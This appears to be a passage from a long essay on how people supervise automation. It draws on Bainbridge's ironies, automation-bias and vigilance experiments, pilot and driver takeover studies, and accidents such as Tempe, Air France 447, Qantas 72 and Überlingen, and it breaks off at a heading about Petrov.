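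A better answer to the objection is to replace several readings with one that means more. The control room at Three Mile Island displayed the reactor's pressure and temperature, but the operators had to work out for themselves whether the two together meant that the water was boiling. A computer can do this continuously:

margin = boiling temperature at the present pressure − actual temperature

The margin reached zero about five and a half minutes into the accident. A single dial showing this would have contradicted the idea that the system had too much water, though the crew might still have suspected a faulty instrument. NRC's *Control Room Design* lists two requirements that followed the accident: a review of each control room's design, and a console that brings together the most important safety readings.

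Professional Mariner reports that the US Navy decided in 2019 to replace the touch-screen controls on its destroyers with mechanical ones. This reduced what sailors have to read, because the position of the two throttle levers shows whether both propellers have the same setting, and a sailor can feel any difference between them in the dark.

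## What monitoring reliable automation does to people

A pair of throttle levers helps only if a sailor looks at or touches them and knows what to do when they don't match. Reliable automation gives people less reason to look and less practice at responding, so a supervisor can get worse at the job even if every display is clear.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Strauch, in *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* (2017), reports that after Three Mile Island, managers, designers and regulators called for removing human operators to eliminate human error. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that this would not work, because designers make errors too, and a designer who tries to eliminate the operator still leaves that person the tasks nobody has worked out how to automate. In practice, the operator has to watch the machine and take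 over when it can't handle a situation.

Taking over requires skill, which fades without use. Bainbridge describes how an experienced operator moves a process to a new level with a few smooth actions, while a beginner overshoots and corrects, so the process swings around the target. After years of watching a machine do this, the expert may perform like the beginner. It is then hard to tell whether a swing comes from the original fault or from the operator's own correction. People usually take over when something has already gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual.

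Operators' knowledge also fades without use, and they learn how a plant behaves mainly by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of 1983 relied on supervisors who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would not have that experience. Operators also need to know what the plant is doing now. In manual plants, some came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to find this out, but a supervisor who has to act at once doesn't have that time.

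Monitoring automation is hard because people must check decisions that the computer was installed to make better than they can. If the computer works faster and weighs more factors than anyone can follow, the supervisor can judge only whether the result looks acceptable. Making operators write down readings doesn't guarantee attention, since people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

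Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automated systems may need the most investment in training. Suppose a plant needs manual intervention once every ten years and five crews share the work. Each crew would have to intervene about once in 50 years, which is longer than a career. If the plant needed intervention every month, each crew would get two or three chances a year to practise.

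Bainbridge's paper also proposes remedies. Where stopping is simple and cheap, the machine should shut itself down. Where a failure develops within seconds, the response has to be automatic. If engineers can't make that response reliable and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they shouldn't build the plant. For slower failures, operators need either a short period of manual control in every shift or practice on a simulator. Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so Bainbridge wanted the training to teach general problem-solving strategies. She also thought that automation should fail obviously, and that if people must check a computer's decisions, the computer should make them by a method and at a speed people can follow, even if this is less efficient.

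### Vigilance and complacency

Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person can watch effectively for rare events for only about half an hour. The evidence came from Norman Mackworth, a psychologist who studied the problem for Britain's Royal Air Force in the 1940s, after radar operators had missed targets late in their watches. Mackworth's volunteers watched a pointer move around a blank dial in small steps and reported the occasional double step. Their accuracy fell by about 10 per cent in the first half hour, then more slowly over the rest of the two-hour session.

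That loss is real, but far too small to show that the task is impossible. A watchkeeper who catches 85 per cent of signals when fresh and 75 per cent after half an hour is still a useful, if unreliable, detector.

Unlike Mackworth's volunteers, most supervisors have other tasks to do, and this seems to matter more than boredom. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people fly a simple simulator for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine handled a third task, detecting system malfunctions. For some participants, the routine caught a constant share of the malfunctions, either high or low, while for others its reliability switched between low and high every ten minutes.

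After about 20 minutes, the people using automation of constant reliability were substantially worse at catching the malfunctions it missed. When monitoring was the only task, people detected the failures very efficiently, whatever the reliability. So the participants were able to see the failures, but missed them when other work drew their attention away.

Looking elsewhere is often sensible. A check on the machine is worth making only if

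chance that something is wrong × harm the check would prevent > cost of neglecting other tasks

As the machine keeps producing correct results, the estimated chance of an error on the left of the inequality shrinks, so a careful person with a full workload will check less. Alberdi and colleagues (2009) object for a related reason to terms such as "over-reliance", which imply that the person's attitude is at fault and that more training is the remedy. Several different mechanisms can make someone miss an event that an alerting system also missed, and training doesn't address all of them. The inequality gives the wrong answer when people underestimate the harm or don't notice that the chance of an error has changed. A supervisor who has seen 1,000 correct results on ordinary days still knows very little about what the system will do when a sensor sticks.

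### Errors of omission and commission

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine despite contrary evidence, and it leads to two kinds of error. In an *error of omission*, a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert. In an *error of commission*, a person follows the machine's incorrect advice or instructions.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured both in an experiment published in 1999. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, gives the details. Eighty students tracked a moving target with a joystick while watching four gauges and a map. Over eight trials, they had to press a button in response to 100 events. Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned these students that the aid was not completely reliable but the gauges and map were.

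The automated aid gave no alert for six events. Students who had the aid missed 41 per cent of these, while students who had only the instruments missed 3 per cent. The aid gave a wrong instruction on six other events, and students followed it 65 per cent of the time, although they could have seen the mistake by glancing at an instrument they knew to be accurate.

Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds. Those who thought it often gave wrong instructions made fewer errors, but this doesn't show that distrust protected them, because students who caught more of the wrong instructions would also have thought they were more common.

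Articles about automation bias often leave out that the students with the aid did better overall:

| Events | Correct responses with the aid | Correct responses without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 12 on which it was silent or wrong | 5.6 | 11.8 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

With the aid, people gave about 11 more correct responses on ordinary events and about six fewer on the other 12 (the middle row follows by subtraction from the reported averages). The aid is therefore worth having if every event matters equally, but not if a mistake on one of those 12 is more than about 1.8 times as serious as an ordinary mistake. In a cockpit or a reactor, the events the automation misses could easily be that much more serious, because its designers will have dealt with the common ones.

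Professional pilots, who may care more than students pressing buttons for course credit, made the same kind of error in a simulator, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). Before the flight, the experimenters reminded the pilots of five indicators of an engine fire besides the alerting system's message. When the system then gave a false fire warning, nearly all of them shut down the engine. On a questionnaire afterwards, they answered that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. In a separate study, 75 per cent of crews with automatic sensing equipment shut down an engine, compared with 25 per cent of those using paper checklists.

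### Does more automation make failures worse?

If automation helps on ordinary days and hurts when it fails, a designer might hope to find a level that gives most of the benefit with little of the harm. In 2014, Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They ranked the conditions in each experiment from least to most automated and measured how closely performance followed that ranking, on a scale from −1 (performance always fell as automation increased) to 1 (it always rose).

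The average for routine performance was 0.51, so more automation usually helped. The average was −0.34 for performance when the automation failed and people had to do the task by hand, and −0.29 for people's awareness of what was going on, so both tended to get worse with more automation. These averages measure how consistent each trend is, not its size, so −0.34 could come from small losses or disastrous ones.

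The losses seemed most likely when automation moved from analysing information to choosing the action. These are the second and third of the four functions that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens described in 2000. A doctor who gets a likely diagnosis from a machine still has to think about treatment, but has much less to think about if the machine recommends the treatment too.

The experimental results conflict, though. Some studies found the full trade-off, others found no loss when the automation failed, and in one well-known study people performed best with a medium level of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such data can predict how people will perform in reasonably complex systems. They share Charles Perrow's view that complex systems differ from simple ones in kind, and would rather derive design principles from observing complex work. The boundary is probably best treated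 as a reason to test a design carefully once the machine starts choosing actions.

### What pilots keep and what they lose

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 active Boeing 747-400 pilots with an average of nearly 18,000 flying hours. The pilots flew a simulator with different combinations of automation switched off. A second pilot carried out routine tasks on request but did not point out problems or offer advice.

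The 16 pilots had lost little of their manual flying skill. When they flew an arrival without the autopilot or the flight director, which shows a pilot which control inputs to make, they strayed from one of 48 assigned courses and five of 48 altitudes. Only two said they practised this at least sometimes.

The pilots had far more trouble keeping track of the flight without the computer that normally handles navigation. Only one finished without a significant error. Four missed descents to altitudes they had just read aloud from the chart, three went below the minimum altitude for the approach, and six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing. They struggled to remember where they were in the procedure and what came next. The old navigation equipment was not the main problem, since all but one could still tune it to a radio beacon and all but one flew to the beacon successfully.

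The researchers also introduced faulty instruments and disabled the system that normally warns pilots. When the altimeter lagged, all 16 pilots said that something was wrong, but five did not check the other altimeters and left their assigned altitude. When the airspeed reading became unreliable, 15 of the 16 followed it until the stall warning went off. Half the pilots resolved the problem after no more than two stall warnings, but the others had between four and 13.

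An experimenter asked the pilots about every two minutes whether they were thinking about the flight. They were thinking about something else 20 per cent of the time when the plane was on autopilot and 7 per cent when they flew fully by hand. Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and had more stall warnings (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their mental skills only if they follow what the automation is doing.

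That is plausible, but the experiment can't establish it. Nobody had tested these pilots before they moved to automated aircraft, so the results show what they could do in the simulator but not how much skill they had lost. Some people may be more easily distracted, with or without an autopilot. Casner and colleagues describe a 1971 experiment that provides better evidence that disuse causes the loss. Pilots trained to proficiency and then stopped flying for four months. Their control of the aircraft held up well, but their memory for procedures deteriorated significantly.

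Pilots' manual control can also suffer if they practise it too little. Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues (2014), in *A flight simulator study to evaluate manual flying skills of airline pilots*, had 57 Airbus pilots fly a 45-minute approach and landing by hand. The pilots had very different amounts of practice and training, and this made a significant difference.

### Doctors after three months with AI

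A 2025 study of colonoscopy suggested that skills might decline much sooner. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues looked at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system to highlight possible growths on the video. They compared examinations done *without* the system in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before the introduction and 22.4 per cent of 648 after it. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

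The drop of six percentage points means doctors found adenomas in about a fifth fewer patients. With this number of patients, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 points. More seriously, the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used the AI. Critics pointed out that the total number of colonoscopies at the centres, with and without AI, nearly doubled between the two periods. Tired or hurried doctors would also find fewer growths, and the patients may have differed in ways the researchers did not measure.

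Even if the AI caused the whole drop, "deskilling" may be the wrong word. Doctors with that much experience probably didn't forget in three months what an adenoma looks like. They may have got used to waiting for the AI to flag adenomas, which would be closer to the complacency in the 1993 experiment. Attention might recover within days of switching the AI off, whereas a lost skill would need retraining. A trial could separate the two by randomly assigning doctors to work with or without AI, then testing all of them without it at intervals.

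### Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, with one operator behind the wheel to take over if necessary. It struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. The NTSB reconstructed the crash from the car's data and its inward-facing camera:

1. The sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the label changed, it discarded her previous movements and had to predict her path afresh. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.
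2. With 1.2 seconds left, the software calculated that a collision was coming. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before any emergency response, to prevent sudden braking for false alarms. During that second the car neither braked hard nor warned the operator.
3. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact. The operator, who had been looking down at a phone, had raised her eyes to the road about a second before the crash. She braked only after it.

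Uber had also switched off Volvo's automatic emergency braking so that it would not interfere with the test system. A few months earlier, the company had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. It banned phones and had cameras that could show whether operators obeyed, but managers rarely looked at the recordings.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment, Uber's weak supervision of its operators, Herzberg's decision to cross there, and Arizona's lack of oversight. Prosecutors did not charge the company. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

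Streaming a television show while testing a car on a public road is hard to excuse, even in a dull job, but Uber had made the operator the only working defence against a fault in experimental software. It had removed an automatic brake, which boredom couldn't affect, and in effect replaced it with someone who had to watch an empty road for hours. The one-second delay made sense only if that person was already reacting. Some of Uber's operators were bound to stop paying attention sooner or later, and by 2018 anyone designing the job could have learned this from the experiments of 1993 and 1999.

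Ordinary drivers have the same job with less supervision. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, quote an e-mail in which Tesla's then president said he missed motorway exits while testing the company's Autopilot because he was busy with e-mails and calls. US regulators later identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse of Autopilot apparently played a part. In December 2023, Tesla recalled two million cars and updated their software with more prominent alerts and extra checks on the driver. The regulators opened an investigation of the update four months later.

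Partly automated cars may not all have this effect on every driver. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload*, describe the earlier research as mixed. Some studies found that drivers using automation had an unsuitable level of mental workload, while others found about the same workload as in ordinary driving.

### The case for human variability

Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, object to treating people as components, even though the problems above can make them look like the weak one. Since the 1950s, they argue, engineers have compared people with machines, found them inconsistent, and tried to reduce that variability through training, procedures, design and automation. But the work never quite matches the designer's idea of it, and the system would stop working if people didn't vary what they do to fill the gap.

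In one example, hospitals introduced a new monitoring system for heart patients in operating theatres. Its standard displays did not suit the rapid changes in blood pressure during surgery, so before each operation the staff relabelled channels and rearranged windows until they had a display they could use. They called it the "normal" screen, although the system's designers had not created it.

The flight before the Lion Air crash also supports the argument. The captain stopped MCAS even though no manual mentioned the system, and a crew that could only follow instructions might not have thought to do so.

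Hollnagel and Dekker, like Bainbridge, think that people become more important as automation advances. They disagree more with her remedies, several of which train people to fit the machine. The weakness of their argument is that it relies on examples and gives no way to tell useful variation from dangerous variation in advance. The operator in Tempe, for example, departed dangerously from the work as Uber had imagined it. Still, they recommend asking workers what gets in their way and what is the stupidest thing the organisation asks them to do, and Uber's operators could probably have told their managers that nobody stays alert alone in a self-driving car all night.

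### What helps, and by how much

Some obvious remedies have done badly in experiments. In a second study for NASA, Skitka tested 48 students working alone and 48 pairs on a shorter version of the same task. The aid again gave six wrong instructions and stayed silent on six events. Other researchers have tested remedies too:

| Remedy | Measured effect |
|---|---|
| A second person to help monitor (Skitka) | No significant effect on either kind of error |
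| The word "Verify" on every instruction from the aid (Skitka) | No significant effect on either kind of error |
| Training that required people to verify instructions (Skitka) | 3.31 wrong instructions followed out of 6, against 3.84 with normal training; not a significant difference |
| Training that explained automation bias (Skitka) | 2.59 followed out of 6, against 3.84; no effect on missed events |
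| Reliability that changes every ten minutes (Parasuraman and colleagues) | Substantially better detection of failures after about 20 minutes |
| Practice with puzzling instrument readings in regular airline training (Casner and colleagues) | No better performance on any of three instrument failures |

Explaining the bias reduced errors of commission by about a third, which is a good result for a short briefing, but people still followed 43 per cent of the wrong instructions. Adding a second person did not help, which is more worrying because many organisations rely on a second person to check the first. People often put in less effort when they share responsibility. In this experiment the second person also had multiplication problems to do, so a partner whose only job was to check might have done better.

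The airline result doesn't show that practice is useless. Only 16 pilots took part, and they reported their own training. Casner and colleagues also suspect that airlines rehearse the same few familiar failures. Training on varied and unexpected failures, as Bainbridge recommended, might prepare people better, though the study can't confirm that.

*Changing reliability* had a clear effect, but no company would deliberately make a safety system worse every ten minutes. Bainbridge also warned against artificial failures because operators would stop trusting the system. Airport security avoids this with software that occasionally inserts the image of a weapon into an X-ray of a real bag, then tells the screener that it was a test. The screener sees more weapons than passengers carry, and the scanner remains as reliable as before. A control room could insert test faults in the same way, provided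 that nobody could mistake a real fault for a test or shut down a healthy plant because of a test.

*Rotation* helps with simple watching. When Mackworth's volunteers alternated half an hour on watch with half an hour of rest, their accuracy held up much better. Half-hour shifts are harder to use in a complicated plant, because Bainbridge observed that operators need 15 to 30 minutes to build up a picture of what is happening, which would take up at least half the shift. Overlapping shifts could avoid this, but they need more staff.

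*Manual practice on the real system* has the drawback that people make mistakes while practising. In Casner's simulator, pilots who steered by hand on the arrival missed 11 of 48 assigned speeds, compared with four of 48 on autopilot. The difference was not statistically significant, but an airline would reasonably prefer such errors to happen in clear weather and light traffic, or in a simulator. Switching off the autopilot may also train the wrong skill, since the pilots' manual skills had faded much less than their thinking skills. They would gain more from practising how to work out where they are and what comes next, which they can do on an ordinary computer.

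## How long it takes to take back control, and who has the last word

A pilot who has kept in practice still needs time to notice that something is wrong and to work out what it is. The inequality in the pool example left out this diagnosis and the machine's own response. With both included, human override can prevent harm only if

time to detect + time to diagnose + time to decide + time to act + time for the system to respond < time until harm

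Once a person has acted, the machine still takes time to respond. That time depends on the machine, and training people does not shorten it. A car travels tens of metres after the driver has hit the brake, and a chemical plant may need several minutes to cool after the operator has opened the right valve.

*Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) describes a typical experiment. In a simulator, the car drives itself at 100 km/h while the driver does a memory task. A takeover request comes 7 seconds before the car would reach a collision ahead, which is 194 metres away at that speed. Stopping takes 48 metres with hard braking (8 m/s²), so the driver has just over 5 seconds to detect, diagnose, decide and press the pedal. With gentler braking (4 m/s²), the driver has 3.5 seconds.

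How long an airliner's crew has to take back control depends a lot on altitude. At Cali, the crew had 13 seconds between the ground warning and the end of the recording. A crew at cruising altitude has miles of air below but can still lose control in under a minute.

A chemical process is usually slower, but it is easy to overestimate how much time it leaves. Suppose the cooling fails in a reactor that can safely get 30°C hotter, and the temperature starts to rise by half a degree a minute. At that rate the operators would have an hour, but heat speeds up most reactions. If the rate doubles every 10°C, a common rule of thumb, the first 10 degrees take about 14 minutes, the next 10 about 7 and the last 10 less than 4, so the operators have about 25 minutes. If emergency cooling takes 5 minutes to work, they have to start it within 20 minutes. By then the temperature will have risen by only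 17 degrees, and the situation may not look urgent.

### How long drivers take

Most measurements of takeover time come from cars. Researchers usually measure from the takeover request to the driver's first deliberate action, such as turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10 per cent of the way.

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, collected 520 average takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The overall average was 2.72 seconds, and the averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Each of these figures is already an average for a group, so individual drivers vary more than this. Comparisons within studies show what makes the difference:

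| Condition | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Larger time budget | +1.35 s |
| Holding a phone or other device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand (few studies) | +1.19 s |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Request by sound instead of only a visual signal (few studies) | −1.41 s |

Drivers with time to spare use it to check the mirrors or adjust their seat, which explains the odd-looking result in the first row. Takeover time therefore measures how fast people choose to act as well as how fast they can. The fourth row is more worrying because participants know that a takeover is coming, and many go through several in an hour, while an owner might drive for months without one. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car.

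Tests of urgent handovers can make designers too optimistic about ordinary ones. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take control when nothing was wrong. Each drove once while watching the system and once while reading a newspaper. The University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) reports that they needed between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds at a simulated 70 mph. Their times were longer and varied more when they had been reading. The slowest driver might have taken over much faster in an emergency, but a car that handed over after 7 seconds would have caught that driver unprepared.

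Newer work has moved away from a single correct time budget. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviewed 100 articles and found recommended budgets from 5 to 15 seconds. In the studies that allowed a comparison, drivers took 2.65 seconds on average to act, and the recommended budget gave them another 6 seconds. The review proposes that the car predict each driver's takeover time from the traffic and the driver's state, then add a buffer. More time isn't always better, because drivers may take a very early request for a false alarm.

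The buffer matters because a driver may start turning the wheel before understanding the situation. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) also reports that in partly automated cars on real roads, drivers often step in without a request. Experiments that measure takeover time from a request leave out the time such a driver needs to notice the problem.

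Average takeover times don't show how long the slowest drivers take, which can be much longer. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues cite, older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84 seconds. If their times followed a lognormal curve, a common shape for reaction times, slightly more than one in 100 would take over 10 seconds.

### The ten seconds in UN Regulation 157

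UN Regulation 157 also sets a ten-second figure. It covers cars that keep their own lane on motorways and has been in force since January 2021, according to the United Nations (2020). The amended text from UNECE, the UN's economic commission for Europe, allows these cars to drive themselves at up to 130 km/h. When the system needs the driver back, it issues a *transition demand* and keeps driving. It must escalate the warning within 4 seconds, including a vibration or similar signal the driver can feel. If the driver still hasn't responded, the car begins a *minimum risk manoeuvre* to bring itself to a stop. It normally can't begin this manoeuvre until at least 10 seconds after the demand.

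Ten seconds is more than three times the average in the meta-analysis, and most drivers would take back control in that time. If a driver is too slow, the car stops rather than crashes, which is the best feature of the rule. At 130 km/h, a car covers 361 metres in 10 seconds and another 163 while braking at 4 m/s², the normal limit for the manoeuvre. For a planned event such as the end of the permitted stretch of road, the system therefore has to issue the demand more than half a kilometre in advance.

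An obstacle can appear much closer than that, so the regulation also requires the car to brake for it without waiting for the driver. After a severe failure of the car or the system, the manoeuvre may start immediately, but the regulation allows for the possibility that the system can no longer meet its requirements.

The system also has to check that the driver is available to take over. It needs at least two signs from the past 30 seconds, such as blinking or a conscious head movement. Without them, it warns the driver and issues a transition demand within 15 seconds. The operator in Tempe had no such check, only a camera whose recordings managers rarely watched.

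### Air France 447, 2009

Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330, left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on the evening of 31 May 2009 with 228 people on board. France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, reconstructed the end of the flight from recorders found on the Atlantic floor two years later. At about 2:00 UTC the captain went to rest, leaving two copilots in the cockpit at 35,000 feet. Ten minutes later the airspeed readings stopped matching, probably because ice crystals had blocked the probes that measure speed (BEA findings, quoted in AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report*, 2012).

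- **2:10:05.** The autopilot disconnected, then the automatic thrust. The copilot on the right said "I have the controls" and pulled the nose up. The speed on the left display dropped from about 275 knots to 60.
- **2:10:16.** The other copilot said that they had lost the speeds. The nose rose to 11 degrees and the aircraft climbed. He asked the flying pilot several times to descend, and the flying pilot lowered the nose, but they kept climbing.
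- **2:10:36.** The left display was correct again after 29 seconds. It showed 223 knots.
- **2:10:51.** A continuous stall warning began. The flying pilot set full thrust and pulled up. Some 15 seconds later, the three speed displays agreed on 185 knots. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet and began to fall.
- **2:11:37.** The copilot on the left took over control. The one on the right took it back almost immediately without saying so.
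- **2:11:42.** The captain came back at about this time. Seconds later the stall warning stopped, after 54 seconds. The aircraft was passing 35,000 feet and losing 10,000 feet a minute.
- **2:12:02.** The flying pilot said that he had no more displays. About 15 seconds later he pushed the nose down. The speed readings returned, and so did the stall warning.
- **2:13:32.** He said that they were about to reach 10,000 feet. Some 15 seconds after that, both copilots were moving their sticks at once, and he told the other to take the controls.
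- **2:14:17.** The ground proximity warning sounded. The recordings ended 11 seconds later, and everyone on board died.

The whole sequence took 4 minutes and 23 seconds. Detection took almost no time, since an alert signalled that the autopilot had disconnected and the crew soon saw that the speeds were wrong. Diagnosis took up most of the time. The continuous stall warning began 46 seconds after the disconnection, and nothing on the recording suggests that anyone in the cockpit ever concluded that the aircraft had stalled.

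The fault itself was mild. If the copilots had kept the nose and the thrust about where they were, they would probably have got through the 29 seconds, as other A330 and A340 crews had after losing their speed readings, and carried on to Paris. Neither copilot called for the procedure for unreliable airspeed, according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*. The BEA's training records list a simulator exercise on unreliable airspeed for both men in the 2008–09 season, about four months before the accident in the flying pilot's case, so AVweb's claim that neither had trained for the procedure isn't quite right. They probably lacked practice at cruising height, where the air is thin and a small movement of the stick has a larger effect.

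The stall warning made the diagnosis harder. The computers ignored the angle of attack when the measured speed was below 60 knots, because an airliner in flight should never be that slow. This one was stalled so deeply that its measured speed fell below that limit, and the warning stopped when the stall was at its worst. When the flying pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning came back, as if he had made a mistake. It is uncertain whether anyone could still have recovered the aircraft by then.

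### Limits that pilots can and cannot exceed

Normally, the A330 would not have stalled however hard the copilot pulled back on the stick. Airbus computers keep the aircraft inside its *flight envelope*, the range of safe speeds, angles and loads. Without reliable speed readings, the computers switched to a reduced set of rules called alternate law, which lacks that protection. The copilot on the left mentioned the change aloud, but the stick felt the same as before, even though pulling it all the way back was now dangerous.

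Kahn and colleagues compare this approach with Boeing's. Airbus sets *hard limits*, which pilots cannot exceed while the protections work. Boeing traditionally sets *soft limits*, which pilots can exceed despite warnings or resistance in the controls. In a Boeing 777, for example, the control wheel gets harder to turn when the aircraft banks too steeply, but the pilot can still turn it further. Boeing's stated principle is that "the pilot is the final authority for the operation of the airplane".

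Hard limits help most when a pilot needs the aircraft's maximum performance. An Airbus pilot facing a mountain can pull the stick all the way back, and the computers will find the steepest climb that won't cause a stall. The Cali crew, in a Boeing 757, had to find that climb by hand and left the speedbrakes extended. The computers on an Airbus such as the A320 retract them in that situation.

Advocates of soft limits usually cite a China Airlines Boeing 747 that fell about 30,000 feet over the Pacific in 1985. The crew pulled out at around 5 g, about twice the load the aircraft was designed to carry in service, and landed in San Francisco with parts of the tail missing. A hard limit might have stopped them from pulling hard enough to recover. But the fall began when the crew mishandled the loss of power in one engine, and an aircraft with hard limits might never have rolled over.

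Both manufacturers' aircraft have very good safety records, so we probably can't tell from accident figures which philosophy is better. Kahn and colleagues conclude that either can work if the manufacturer applies it consistently and pilots understand it. MCAS met neither condition. It was an automatic function that repeatedly worked against the pilots, even though Boeing promises pilots the last word.

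### Qantas 72, 2008

A hard limit depends on the data the computer uses to locate it. On 7 October 2008, Qantas Flight 72, also an A330, was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when one of its three air data units began sending brief false readings, or spikes. ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian investigators' final report, explains how the spikes got past a check designed to stop them.

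The flight control computers compared the angle of attack from all three units and normally used the average of the first two. If either of those differed too much from the others, the computers kept using an earlier value for 1.2 seconds. A single spike would be over by then. But if a second spike arrived 1.2 seconds after the first, just as the computers went back to live data, they could accept it as real.

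Two minutes after the fault began, the computers reacted to a dangerously high angle of attack that did not exist and commanded the nose down for less than two seconds. The dive threw almost everyone without a seat belt against the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured. The captain later told investigators that he had pulled back on the stick and that at first it seemed to have no effect. The aircraft pitched down again, less severely, about two and a half minutes later. The crew landed at Learmonth, in Western Australia, 50 minutes after the first dive.

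This was the only known case of its kind in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the similar A340. The ATSB judged that the flaw was very unlikely to have caused anything worse, and considered its rarity acceptable for a fault of that severity. This record is a fair defence of hard limits, since pilots who can stall an aircraft would surely do so more than once in 28 million hours. However, peer reviews, a safety assessment and simulations had all missed the flaw, which is worrying, and comparing three sensors had seemed to protect fully against a bad reading.

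### Überlingen, 2002: two opposite orders

At Überlingen, in southern Germany, the pilots had to choose between following a person's instruction and following a machine's. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev Tu-154 and a DHL Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were approaching each other at 36,000 feet. Both carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that tracks nearby aircraft by radio. If two aircraft get too close, their TCAS units coordinate by data link so that one crew hears an order to climb and the other an order to descend.

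One controller in Zurich was handling two workstations while a colleague rested. Technicians had taken the main telephone line out of service, so controllers in Karlsruhe who saw the danger on their radar could not get through. The Zurich controller noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend 43 seconds before the collision. Seven seconds later, the onboard collision-avoidance system, TCAS, issued instructions for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend.

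The Boeing's crew obeyed TCAS. The Tupolev's crew discussed the contradiction, heard the controller repeat the instruction, and kept descending. The controller had no display of the TCAS orders and didn't know that the Boeing was descending too. All 71 people on the two aircraft died, many of them schoolchildren.

Either order would have worked if both crews had followed the same source, whether the controller or TCAS. The rules at the time were not clear enough about which had priority, and the Tupolev's manuals tended to give it to the controller. Seventeen months earlier, two Japan Airlines jets had come within a few hundred feet of each other after one crew followed a controller and the other followed TCAS.

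The International Civil Aviation Organization tightened the rule in 2003. Pilots must now follow a TCAS order at once, even if it contradicts air traffic control, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Once a crew reports such an order, the controller must not instruct that aircraft to change its path until the crew says the conflict is over.

TCAS takes priority over the controller here because there is so little time. It typically issues its order less than 40 seconds before the aircraft would meet, and a spoken instruction, a reply and a correction can use up half of that. TCAS also has a direct link to both aircraft, which the controller lacks, so it can make sure the orders are compatible. The pilots still move the controls, and TCAS has authority only over climbing or descending for the next half-minute.

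### A system that pulls up for the pilot

In a fighter aircraft, even half a minute can be too long. A pilot in a hard turn can black out, or can concentrate on a target and miss the ground coming up. The US Air Force began to equip its F-16s with an Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, in 2014. It works in a loop:

1. The computer predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a digital map of the terrain.
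2. It also works out the path that the aircraft would follow if an automatic recovery began now.
3. When that recovery would only just clear the ground, the system takes control, rolls the wings level and pulls up at about 5 g.
4. Once the aircraft is clear, the pilot gets control back.

The automatic recovery starts so late that an alert pilot would already have pulled up. Engineers chose this timing because they put avoiding harm and not getting in the pilot's way ahead of preventing collisions, since pilots would switch off a system that kept interrupting them. A pilot can override the recovery with the controls or hold down a switch to stop it.

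In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona blacked out in a turn of more than 8 g. The F-16 dived at supersonic speed while the instructor, in another aircraft, called over the radio for the student to recover. Auto GCAS pulled the jet up below 9,000 feet, and the student regained consciousness during the recovery. By mid-2019 the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, had counted eight pilots saved in seven incidents, and later counts exceed ten pilots. These totals come from organisations that are proud of the system, but a recording of an unconscious pilot's aircraft levelling out is hard to explain unless the system recovered it.

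An override button would have been useless to that student because the pilot's time to detect, in the inequality at the start of this section, was longer than the rest of the flight.

### Petrov, and what one case can show

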